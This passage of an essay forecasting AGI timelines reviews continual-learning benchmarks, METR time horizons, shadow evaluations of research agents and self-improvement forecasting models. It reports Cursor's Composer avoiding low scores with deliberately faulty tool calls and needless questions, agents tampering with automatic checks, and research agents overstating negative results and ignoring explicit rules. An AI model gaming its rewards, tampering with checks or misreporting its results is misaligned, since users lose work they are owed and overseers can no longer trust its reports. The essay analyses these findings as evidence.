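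Patel also sees a sign of the gap in companies' spending on teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that either models will soon learn such things for themselves, which makes the spending pointless, or they won't, which means AGI is not imminent. This leaves out the possibility that expensive advance training could automate a lot of work that is much the same everywhere, because once a company has taught a model to use a spreadsheet, every copy can do it. Such training still wouldn't teach a model the habits of one office.

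The *AI 2027* forecaster gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel. The date is earlier because the forecaster expects AI that programs better than people to speed up the research that leads to continual learning. Which forecast is more accurate therefore depends partly on whether AI research itself requires the kind of learning that models lack.

### Tests of recall

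AISI listed two tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, as ways to follow progress on adaptability. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, LoCoMo tests memory of long conversations through questions, summaries of events and dialogue that includes images. LongMemEval tests whether a model can combine information from several sessions, keep track of facts that change and decline to answer when the history has too little evidence.

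Both measure recall, and good recall doesn't guarantee better work. An assistant may remember that a client disliked the last three reports and still write a fourth with the same faults. Skill can also improve without recall, as when people get better at typing without remembering their practice sessions. A later version, LongMemEval-V2, comes closer to workplace experience, with questions about the procedures and recurring failures in an agent's earlier work on websites. But it still doesn't test whether the agent gets better at that work.

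### Tests of improvement

To measure improvement, an evaluator has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without its earlier experience. Otherwise a strong model that learns nothing looks better than a weak one that learns a lot. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

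An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

One of the benchmark's six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. An agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so its score should rise as it learns how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

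| Model | Gain with full history in context | Gain with the model's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The 25.4% was the best result of any system. Asawa and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that keeping the full history beats systems designed to manage memory. Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the full history, though the difference is within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, did as well as the full history. Claude Opus 4.7, a more expensive model than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5%, so more capable models may not be better at learning from experience.

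The best system improved little on three of the six tasks: poker, programming in an unfamiliar codebase and inference from medical studies. On the database, agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task and a chance to write or revise skills. Working through the tasks in sequence raised the score, compared with doing each task afresh, in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The average rise was between six and ten percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in healthcare, from 38% to 62%. Much of that rise came from questions with one short correct answer, on which its score went from 32% to 86%. It may have learned the expected form of the answers as well as,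 or instead of, any medicine. Employees also have to learn what form their work should take, but that is one of the easier parts of a job.

In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also had two of the models keep their history and feedback but write no skills. On average, these models did almost exactly as well as when they wrote skills. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than the others and reused them less.

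In AI research, experience seems to save agents time without improving the final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on sequences of three to five related machine learning tasks, with half an hour for each. The agents either continued in the same session or started a new one for every task. A quarter of the way through a task, agents with experience scored 24 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the deadline their lead was 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, while the other four agents finished within a point of their scores without it.

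The early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner and, for some agents, from that solution being better. After Qin and colleagues subtracted these effects, no agent had any advantage left. Some agents applied an old lesson where it didn't fit and got stuck with a weaker approach. More encouragingly, on artificial tasks that shared the same data, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later task than on the first. Five half-hour tasks take less time than an employee's first day, so the experiment may have been too short to show much accumulated experience.

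*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on the most realistic work but doesn't compare them with a reset agent. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, an engineer maintains an old processor design, first listing the bug fixes it lacks and eventually writing a notice to customers about its faults. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, with a second attempt after feedback.

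These scores are weak evidence of how much the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of the sequences. It is also possible that Opus 5 learned a lot but the increasing difficulty of the assignments cancelled out the benefit. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that measuring how much experience helps would require a second run in which the agent's memory is reset before each sequence.

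These four benchmarks show that agents can benefit from experience while their weights stay fixed. None of them compares the agents' improvement with that of people doing the same tasks, so they don't show how far agents lag behind a new employee.

### Experiments that change the weights

AISI suggested methods like the one in *Self-Adapting Language Models* as an early indicator of progress on continual learning, especially if they moved from the laboratory into real applications. In that June 2025 paper, Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own training data and then trained it on that data. For instance, a model could write questions and answers about a company handbook and train on them, after which it might not need the handbook in its context.

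The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model edit its own weights directly. They gave the 27-billion-weight model its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming workspace without training tools. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits, and the best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as an employee's would. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

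A larger model can also do the editing. The Rio Times reports that researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change probably helped the model make better use of mathematics it already knew, rather than teaching it much that was new. In both experiments the answers were easy to check, which is often not the case at work.

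Some products already retrain on what their users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. It trains Composer, its programming agent, in a similar way and produces a new version every five hours. The measured gains were small. Users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to daily.dev. Composer also learned to avoid low scores without doing better work, such as by deliberately making faulty tool calls or asking unnecessary questions to put off an edit.

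At least one product, Cursor, learns from deployment by updating its model's weights, but it learns from all its users together. Suppose an update raises the share of edits that users keep from 60% to 62%. You would need about 9,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A programmer who reviews 50 edits a day would take about nine months to supply that many for one version, while Cursor's typing suggestions, with more than 400 million requests a day, reach that number in about two seconds. Pooling is therefore a good way to learn what programmers in general want, but not what one team wants, which a new colleague can often learn from a single explanation.

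As of November 2026, there seems to be no public evidence that any deployed system updates its weights to learn an individual job as a person would. The start-up Trajectory is trying to get closer to this by retraining openly available models on feedback from a customer's workplace. Inc. Russia reports that Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory's platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation, but gives no measurements of how much the models have improved.

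## Staying on course through long, open-ended work

Even an agent that forgets everything between assignments would be very useful if it could finish a long assignment without help. Suppose a company gives an analyst six weeks and $20,000 to find out why customers cancel their subscriptions. The analyst has to plan the work, perhaps starting with the cancellation records and interviewing customers later, and stay on the question when interesting side issues come up. If a faulty query leaves out half the customers, the analyst should notice. If the records don't contain the answer, the analyst should abandon them while there is still time to try something else. The analyst also has to budget well, since handing in a weak answer after a week with most of the money unspent is as bad as running out of money in week three.

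Length and openness make work hard for different reasons. Length is the time a task takes a skilled person, and longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. Openness is how much the worker has to decide, including which approach to take and when the answer is good enough. A task can be long but fairly closed, like translating a 600-page manual, or quick but very open, like writing one good exam question. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman looked for progress on both. On a fast timeline, he expected agents to keep up "coherent and adaptive planning" for several hours, and eventually perhaps months, on tasks without clear right answers. Most of the data since then measure only length.

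### METR's time horizons

METR times people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons in human working time, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

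P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

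The readings for the last two models are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models fail. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which developers have their own reasons to train for.

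The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Her METR colleague David Rein has stressed that the organisation means it when it calls the measurement extremely noisy. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best treated as a lower bound.

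The way an evaluator scores cheating also affects the result. An agent may pass a task's automatic check without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the check. Suppose an agent honestly solves 45% of tasks of a certain length and passes another 10% by cheating. Its 50% horizon is shorter than that length if cheating counts as failure, and longer if it counts as success. With β at 0.53, which fits METR's first readings for Opus 4.6, counting cheating as success would more than double the horizon.

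In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the series. Newsroom America reports that they added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but the human times for its long tasks are again estimates, so Cotra's objection still applies.

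### If every minute carries the same risk

An agent might fail long tasks simply because every minute of work carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, as every step does in AISI's hundred-step example. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on a four-hour task has a 25% chance on an eight-hour one. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, its success rate is 80% at a length of h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, and 99% at about h/70.

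On its original task suite, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A constant failure rate would give an 80% time horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
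| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the GPT-5 readings, which also come from the original suite. The Opus 4.6 readings are METR's first estimates, made before it lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. Every model falls short of the prediction. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon gained two minutes.

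These figures are evidence against a single failure rate that applies to every task. They don't show that the failure rate changes during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, perhaps because the second half involves an unfamiliar programming language. Within each half, the risk of failure per minute is constant. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon is 41 minutes, about a fifth as long instead of the third that a single constant rate would give. An employer who could tell the two kinds of task apart could trust the agent with much longer tasks from the first half.

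Another possibility is that agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, when they misread the task, and are fairly safe once they have understood it. Checking the agent's initial plan would help with early mistakes, while better task selection would help with a mixture. Horizons can't show which explanation is right, so an evaluator would have to look at when each failed attempt went wrong, or give agents short and long versions of the same task.

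Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie near the top of this flat stretch, where METR's curve assumes a steady rise, so part of their shortfall may come from that assumption.

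### Long work with a clear test

Agents have finished at least one project much longer than anything in METR's suite. They ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Porting software means rewriting it for another language or platform while keeping its behaviour the same. A programmer porting 1,000 lines every working day would have needed more than two years to get through Bun's 535,496 lines of code.

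The agents got through almost 49,000 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to cover that in an eight-hour day, so people can't have checked most of the work line by line. A port doesn't depend on such checking, because the old program gives the right answer for any input. If the new version's output differs, something is wrong, and the difference often shows roughly where. An agent can then redo only the faulty part.

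The Bun port shows that length alone no longer puts a project out of reach for AI agents. It doesn't show that any agent has a time horizon of two years, because the project could be split into many smaller jobs and the engineer was there to step in. The port also required little of the judgement that open-ended work needs. The goal never changed, and nobody had to decide whether a port was the right project or whether the result was interesting.

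### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on long, open-ended work. The group, led from Princeton University, includes Newman and researchers from AISI. They took the central research questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent tried to answer each question and write a paper good enough for such a conference, and the original authors then reviewed its paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it.

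The method avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. Benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out open-ended research. Developers who send AI-written papers to anonymous conference reviewers can submit many and report only the acceptances. The reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. In this method, the original authors had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether an agent had made progress. The agent also couldn't look up their findings.

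Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for Anthropic's models, more credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and full web access. Kirgis and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.8 because it did best in trial runs, and ran it in OpenClaw, a program that works with models from different companies. One question was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data.

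| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their initial ideas were good and close to those of the original authors, which impressed the reviewers. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, got negative results and dropped the ideas. The datasets were too small to show that the ideas didn't work, but the agents presented the negative results as real findings.

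The agents were also bad at changing course. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining five and a half days. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get regular reviews from other AI tools, and in dozens of rounds of revision, none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text and carrying on.

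Both finished with hours left and more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could see their spending and had been told to use the rest. They had rushed through the first exploration in a few hours. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, and both papers violated the conference's technical requirements.

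Since OpenClaw might have caused some of these failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with the same time and budget, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. Nearly all the same failures occurred, so neither Opus 4.8 nor OpenClaw can be the only cause. A program designed for research, such as one with a separate agent managing the budget, might still do better.

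The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, which could have lowered the scores for significance and originality. This is less likely to explain the complaints about data and unsupported conclusions, many of which the agents had also made in their own reviews. The lack of a human comparison is a bigger limitation. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher with only six days might also have written a poor paper, but would probably not have stopped early.

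Two papers are too few for a failure rate, and judging an agent's log takes a lot of interpretation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and say they sought collaborators who did not all share it. Some of their co-authors think the agents failed because they lacked creativity, and others think the agents became locked into a view early and couldn't make use of criticism. The second problem sounds easier to fix, since an agent that hadn't written the earlier drafts could take over after each bad review.

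### How often people step in at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give agents real work every day, which provides far more cases than the shadow evaluations but less detail about each. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. People therefore helped the agents achieve much of what the company counted as success. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text the agents produced, but plans are short compared with code, so this figure doesn't show how much of the planning people did.

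OpenAI's November update estimates that from March to October, the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the risk of failure per minute were constant and the longer tasks typically took twice as long, their success rate would be the square of the rate for the shorter ones, or 5% in March and 21% in October. OpenAI's estimates are well above those figures. As in METR's data, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant risk would imply.

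The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring can go on for days but requires few decisions, which may be why agents do well at it. According to TechRadar, agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

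All these rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. As they come to trust agents with harder work, the success rate can stay flat or fall while the agents improve, so the rise since March probably understates the progress. But for its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, so this exclusion may have made the agents look better.

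Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at about 9 minutes inside Google. The horizons he estimates from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark horizons three or four times as long as the workplace ones. Some of the remaining difference may come from how he converts index scores into horizons, but the messier tasks at work are the more obvious explanation. How much this should change a forecast depends on whether the two kinds of horizon grow at the same rate.

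### Running a shop and raising money

Field trials give agents goals that involve the outside world. In Project Vend, Claude ran an unprofitable vending machine business. AISI also describes AI Village, in which teams of agents take on challenges such as raising money for a charity. Both had revealed surprising weaknesses by 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so these results are poor evidence of what a current model would earn.

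The trials still show that a clear test has to help an agent find its mistakes as well as score its results. Profit and the amount of money raised are clear scores, but neither helps much with finding mistakes. If a shop loses $50 in a week, the cause may be a price set ten days ago, a discount that a customer talked the agent into, or bad luck. The agent also can't return to last Monday and try another price on the same customers. In the Bun port, a failed test appeared within minutes and pointed to a particular piece of code. An agent could therefore port half a million lines of code and still run a shop badly, even with a clear score.

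### Whether reliability and good use of extra time are one skill

Reliability and the ability to gain from extra working time could plausibly be the same skill, because an agent that catches and corrects its own mistakes will fail less often and also make good use of more time. If they are the same, a forecaster would need to track only one and could expect the other to rise with it.

The agent that does better on a short deadline can be the worse choice for longer work. In a hypothetical example, agent A gets a task right 80% of the time but never notices when it has failed. Agent B gets it right only 50% of the time but notices 90% of its failures and starts again. A is better if there is time for only one attempt. B succeeds 73% of the time with two attempts, 83% with three and 87% with four, while A stays at 80%.

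This assumes that B's attempts are independent. If B tries the same bad approach each time, noticing the failure doesn't help. Something similar happened in the shadow evaluations. The agents kept finding serious faults in their own reviews, and they had the time and money to start again. They were reliable enough to do all the engineering, but they gained little from five more days. They lacked the ability to abandon a failing approach, which doesn't come from being reliable on single steps or from detecting errors.

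Current agents make good use of extra time when a score is available, as Fable 5.1's late gains in TasteVal showed. But Fable rarely checked whether a gain was due to chance, so it had become better at using time without becoming careful about this. METR's measurements of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may show a similar pattern, since the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved, though the flat stretch that Fithian found weakens this evidence.

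Reliability and good use of time therefore both depend on noticing errors, but progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. The most direct test would be to give the same agents open-ended questions with budgets of one, six and twenty days and see whose papers improve with more time. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. If those models use their whole budget and still submit essentially their first day's idea with more caveats, the problem will lie more in judging when to start over than in budgeting time.

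## From an uneven profile to a date

A forecaster who knows how far each capability lags still has to decide how the lags combine before estimating when most cognitive work will be automated. Some forecasters extrapolate each capability separately, some count the breakthroughs still missing, and others model how the slowest part of the work holds back the rest.

### Extrapolating each capability

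If a capability improves at a steady exponential rate, then

time left = doubling time × log₂(improvement needed).

Suppose a job requires both coding and judgement. Coding has to become eight times better and doubles every 3 months, while judgement only has to become twice as good but doubles every 14 months. (TasteVal found that experimental taste doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months after.) An eightfold improvement is three doublings, so coding takes 9 months. Judgement needs only one doubling, but that takes 14 months, so judgement sets the date even though its gap is smaller.

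The answer changes if one skill can replace the other. If either is enough on its own, AI can do the job after 9 months. Strength in one might instead make up for only some weakness in the other. Suppose the job depends on the product of the two. That product has to grow 16-fold, which is four doublings, and it grows by about 0.4 of a doubling a month. AI can then do the job in just under ten months, when judgement is only 1.6 times as good as at the start. Forecasters who agree on every gap and every rate can still disagree about the date if they make different assumptions about how the skills combine.

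The rates are uncertain. TasteVal's recent doubling time has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the eightfold improvement could take from 5 to 15 months, and at the slow end coding would finish last.

The rate of progress can also change abruptly. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a compute multiplier of 0.12 on TasteVal. If that had doubled every 14 months, models would have matched the experts' 1.0 after 43 months, in about March 2029. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.60 13 months after GPT-5.

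The best-known forecasts of this kind extrapolate METR's time horizons, and the target horizon may be even less certain than the rate of growth. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wonders whether automating a laboratory's coding would take an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, so reaching it would take about ten more doublings, or almost three and a half years at four months per doubling.

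Kokotajlo expects the doublings to get faster, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In December 2025, his settings put the automation of coding in 2029. If the doublings never sped up, the date was 2034, or 2030 if each kept taking about four months, as they had recently. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity, since the setting for whether doublings get easier can move the date from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle that setting's value, and prefers more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up people's work.

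Extrapolation also needs a trend, and question choice doesn't have a clear one yet.

### Counting missing breakthroughs

Newman wrote in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* that he would expect AGI within three or four years to require at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models. In his slow scenario, such breakthroughs come only every few years. If AGI takes three more breakthroughs and they arrive at random, the chance that all three arrive within four years is 76% at an average rate of one a year, and 15% at one every three years.

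Adam Khoja, who helped propose the ten-ability profile of AGI, thinks a single breakthrough may be enough. He and Laura Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that they expected only continual learning to need a breakthrough, and that it probably wouldn't need a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the profile by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine abilities add up to 90%, so even with full marks on those, the model would need more than half of the points for continual learning.

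Khoja's odds don't require unusually fast science. If only the breakthrough were missing, and it were equally likely to come at any time, the odds would imply an average wait of roughly three to five years. That is close to the pace in Newman's slow scenario, although Newman was counting breakthroughs of any kind and Khoja needs a particular one. Much of the difference between Khoja and Newman comes from how many breakthroughs each thinks are missing.

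That number depends on judgements that are hard to check. IntPhys 2, for example, tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and in 2025 the best models barely beat chance. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering might well fix this, but noted that researchers such as Yann LeCun have argued that more fundamental advances may be needed. If a second breakthrough were needed, independent of the first and equally hard, Khoja's 50% would fall to 25% and his 80% to 64%.

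The past rate of breakthroughs may also be a poor guide to the future rate if AI starts to make them. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark argues that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new research directions. Newman suggested that progress could also speed up without any new technique, if steady improvement crosses a threshold nobody had noticed and has the effect of a breakthrough. A count of breakthroughs can't easily account for either possibility, because it treats breakthroughs as separate from the models' gradual progress.

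### Amdahl's law and its limits

Counting breakthroughs says little about what happens while some are still missing. For that, a forecaster needs to know how much a partly capable AI speeds up the whole job. Suppose the job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction f of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f and the faster part takes f/s, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

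Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speed-up. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, and the speed-up is 1.8. Making that half infinitely fast would only raise the speed-up to 2. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up is 5.3.

The formula keeps the mix of tasks fixed, but people change how they work when part of it gets faster. A researcher whose code now takes minutes might test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. The next table shows what a tenfold speed-up in coding would do for someone who used to split their time equally between coding and planning, and now divides it as well as possible.

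| Can more coding replace planning? | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| No, every project needs both in fixed proportions | 1.8 times |
| Partly (output is the geometric mean of the two) | 3.2 times |
| Yes, completely | 10 times |

A skill that AI lacks may hold work back a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether more of something else can take its place.

### The exchange between Ruthenis and Greenblatt

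Thane Ruthenis and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about this in early 2025, in the discussion of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. Greenblatt raised the possibility of a tenfold speed-up, while Ruthenis was sceptical because he thought computing power and taste were the scarce inputs. Ruthenis divided AI research into routine engineering, harder systems design, new ideas and decisions about which approaches to pursue. Faster engineering would give senior researchers more results, but they would still have to think about them and talk to one another at human speed.

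Laboratories presumably had no spare chips for ten times as many small experiments either, and AI engineers would use some of the computing power. Ruthenis argued that if a shortage of competent engineers had been holding companies back, they would already have hired more.

Greenblatt supported his view that engineering is most of the labour by noting that AI companies seemed to want fast, capable engineers about as much as they wanted research scientists. Engineers can set up more experiments and also make each one cheaper to run. No company could hire people who worked ten times faster, around the clock and almost for free. He estimated that running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a quarter of the time would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to a salary.

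Greenblatt and Ruthenis were partly discussing different quantities. Greenblatt was defending a tenfold increase in the effective labour that goes into AI research. He accepted that a shortage of computing power might keep progress from speeding up nearly as much, though he thought this somewhat unlikely. He also attributed only about two-fifths of past progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger budgets and better hardware. But Ruthenis rejected the tenfold increase in labour too.

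Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Greenblatt was right that AI could take over a lot of engineering without being AGI. But people report smaller productivity gains, from 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates are hard to interpret, but Ruthenis would expect a gap between code written and work achieved. TasteVal is evidence against the assumption that AI's taste would stay poor, at least for choosing and interpreting experiments.

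The evidence on computing power is less clear. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 equally skilled copies that think 30 times faster. They expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back progress even with 900 times as much thinking. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure this from changes in relative prices as inconclusive.

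They also cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for pre-training by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 in the largest ones. The difference gives some support to Ruthenis's view that small experiments are an imperfect guide to large models, but the estimates also show progress at small scale.

### How the AI Futures Model uses research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built its forecasting model around the same two inputs, engineering and taste. It divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, the model extrapolates time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and AI research no longer needs people. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches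 the limits of intelligence.

Once coding is fully automated, making it faster adds less and less, because computing power limits the number of experiments. But better taste can keep raising the rate of progress with the same number of chips. The same inputs therefore end up scarce in the model as in Ruthenis's argument, but in the model AI's taste improves along with everything else.

The speed of the last stage depends heavily on whether there is a "taste-only singularity", in which, after AI research is fully automated, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before because of better taste, without extra computing power or better coding. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, five take 7.4 years. If each takes 30% less time,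 five take 2.8 years, and any number of further doublings would fit into the next seven months until the process reached some physical limit.

In December 2025, with the settings used by Eli Lifland, who works on the model with Kokotajlo, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the typical simulation. Doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. AI can still reach superintelligence in the model without a taste-only singularity, because computing power also grows. Artificial superintelligence here means AI that beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

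How a forecasting model treats AI's contribution to research can matter more than new data. The settings Lifland considers most likely put superhuman coding about five years later than the group's earlier model did. The largest part of that difference, about two years, came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The earlier model had mistakenly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find.

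### Putting TasteVal's result into the model

The AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast taste improves had been little more than an informed guess, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. TasteVal provided a direct measurement, which Sherburn tried with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. Those settings had taste doubling about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on TasteVal it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

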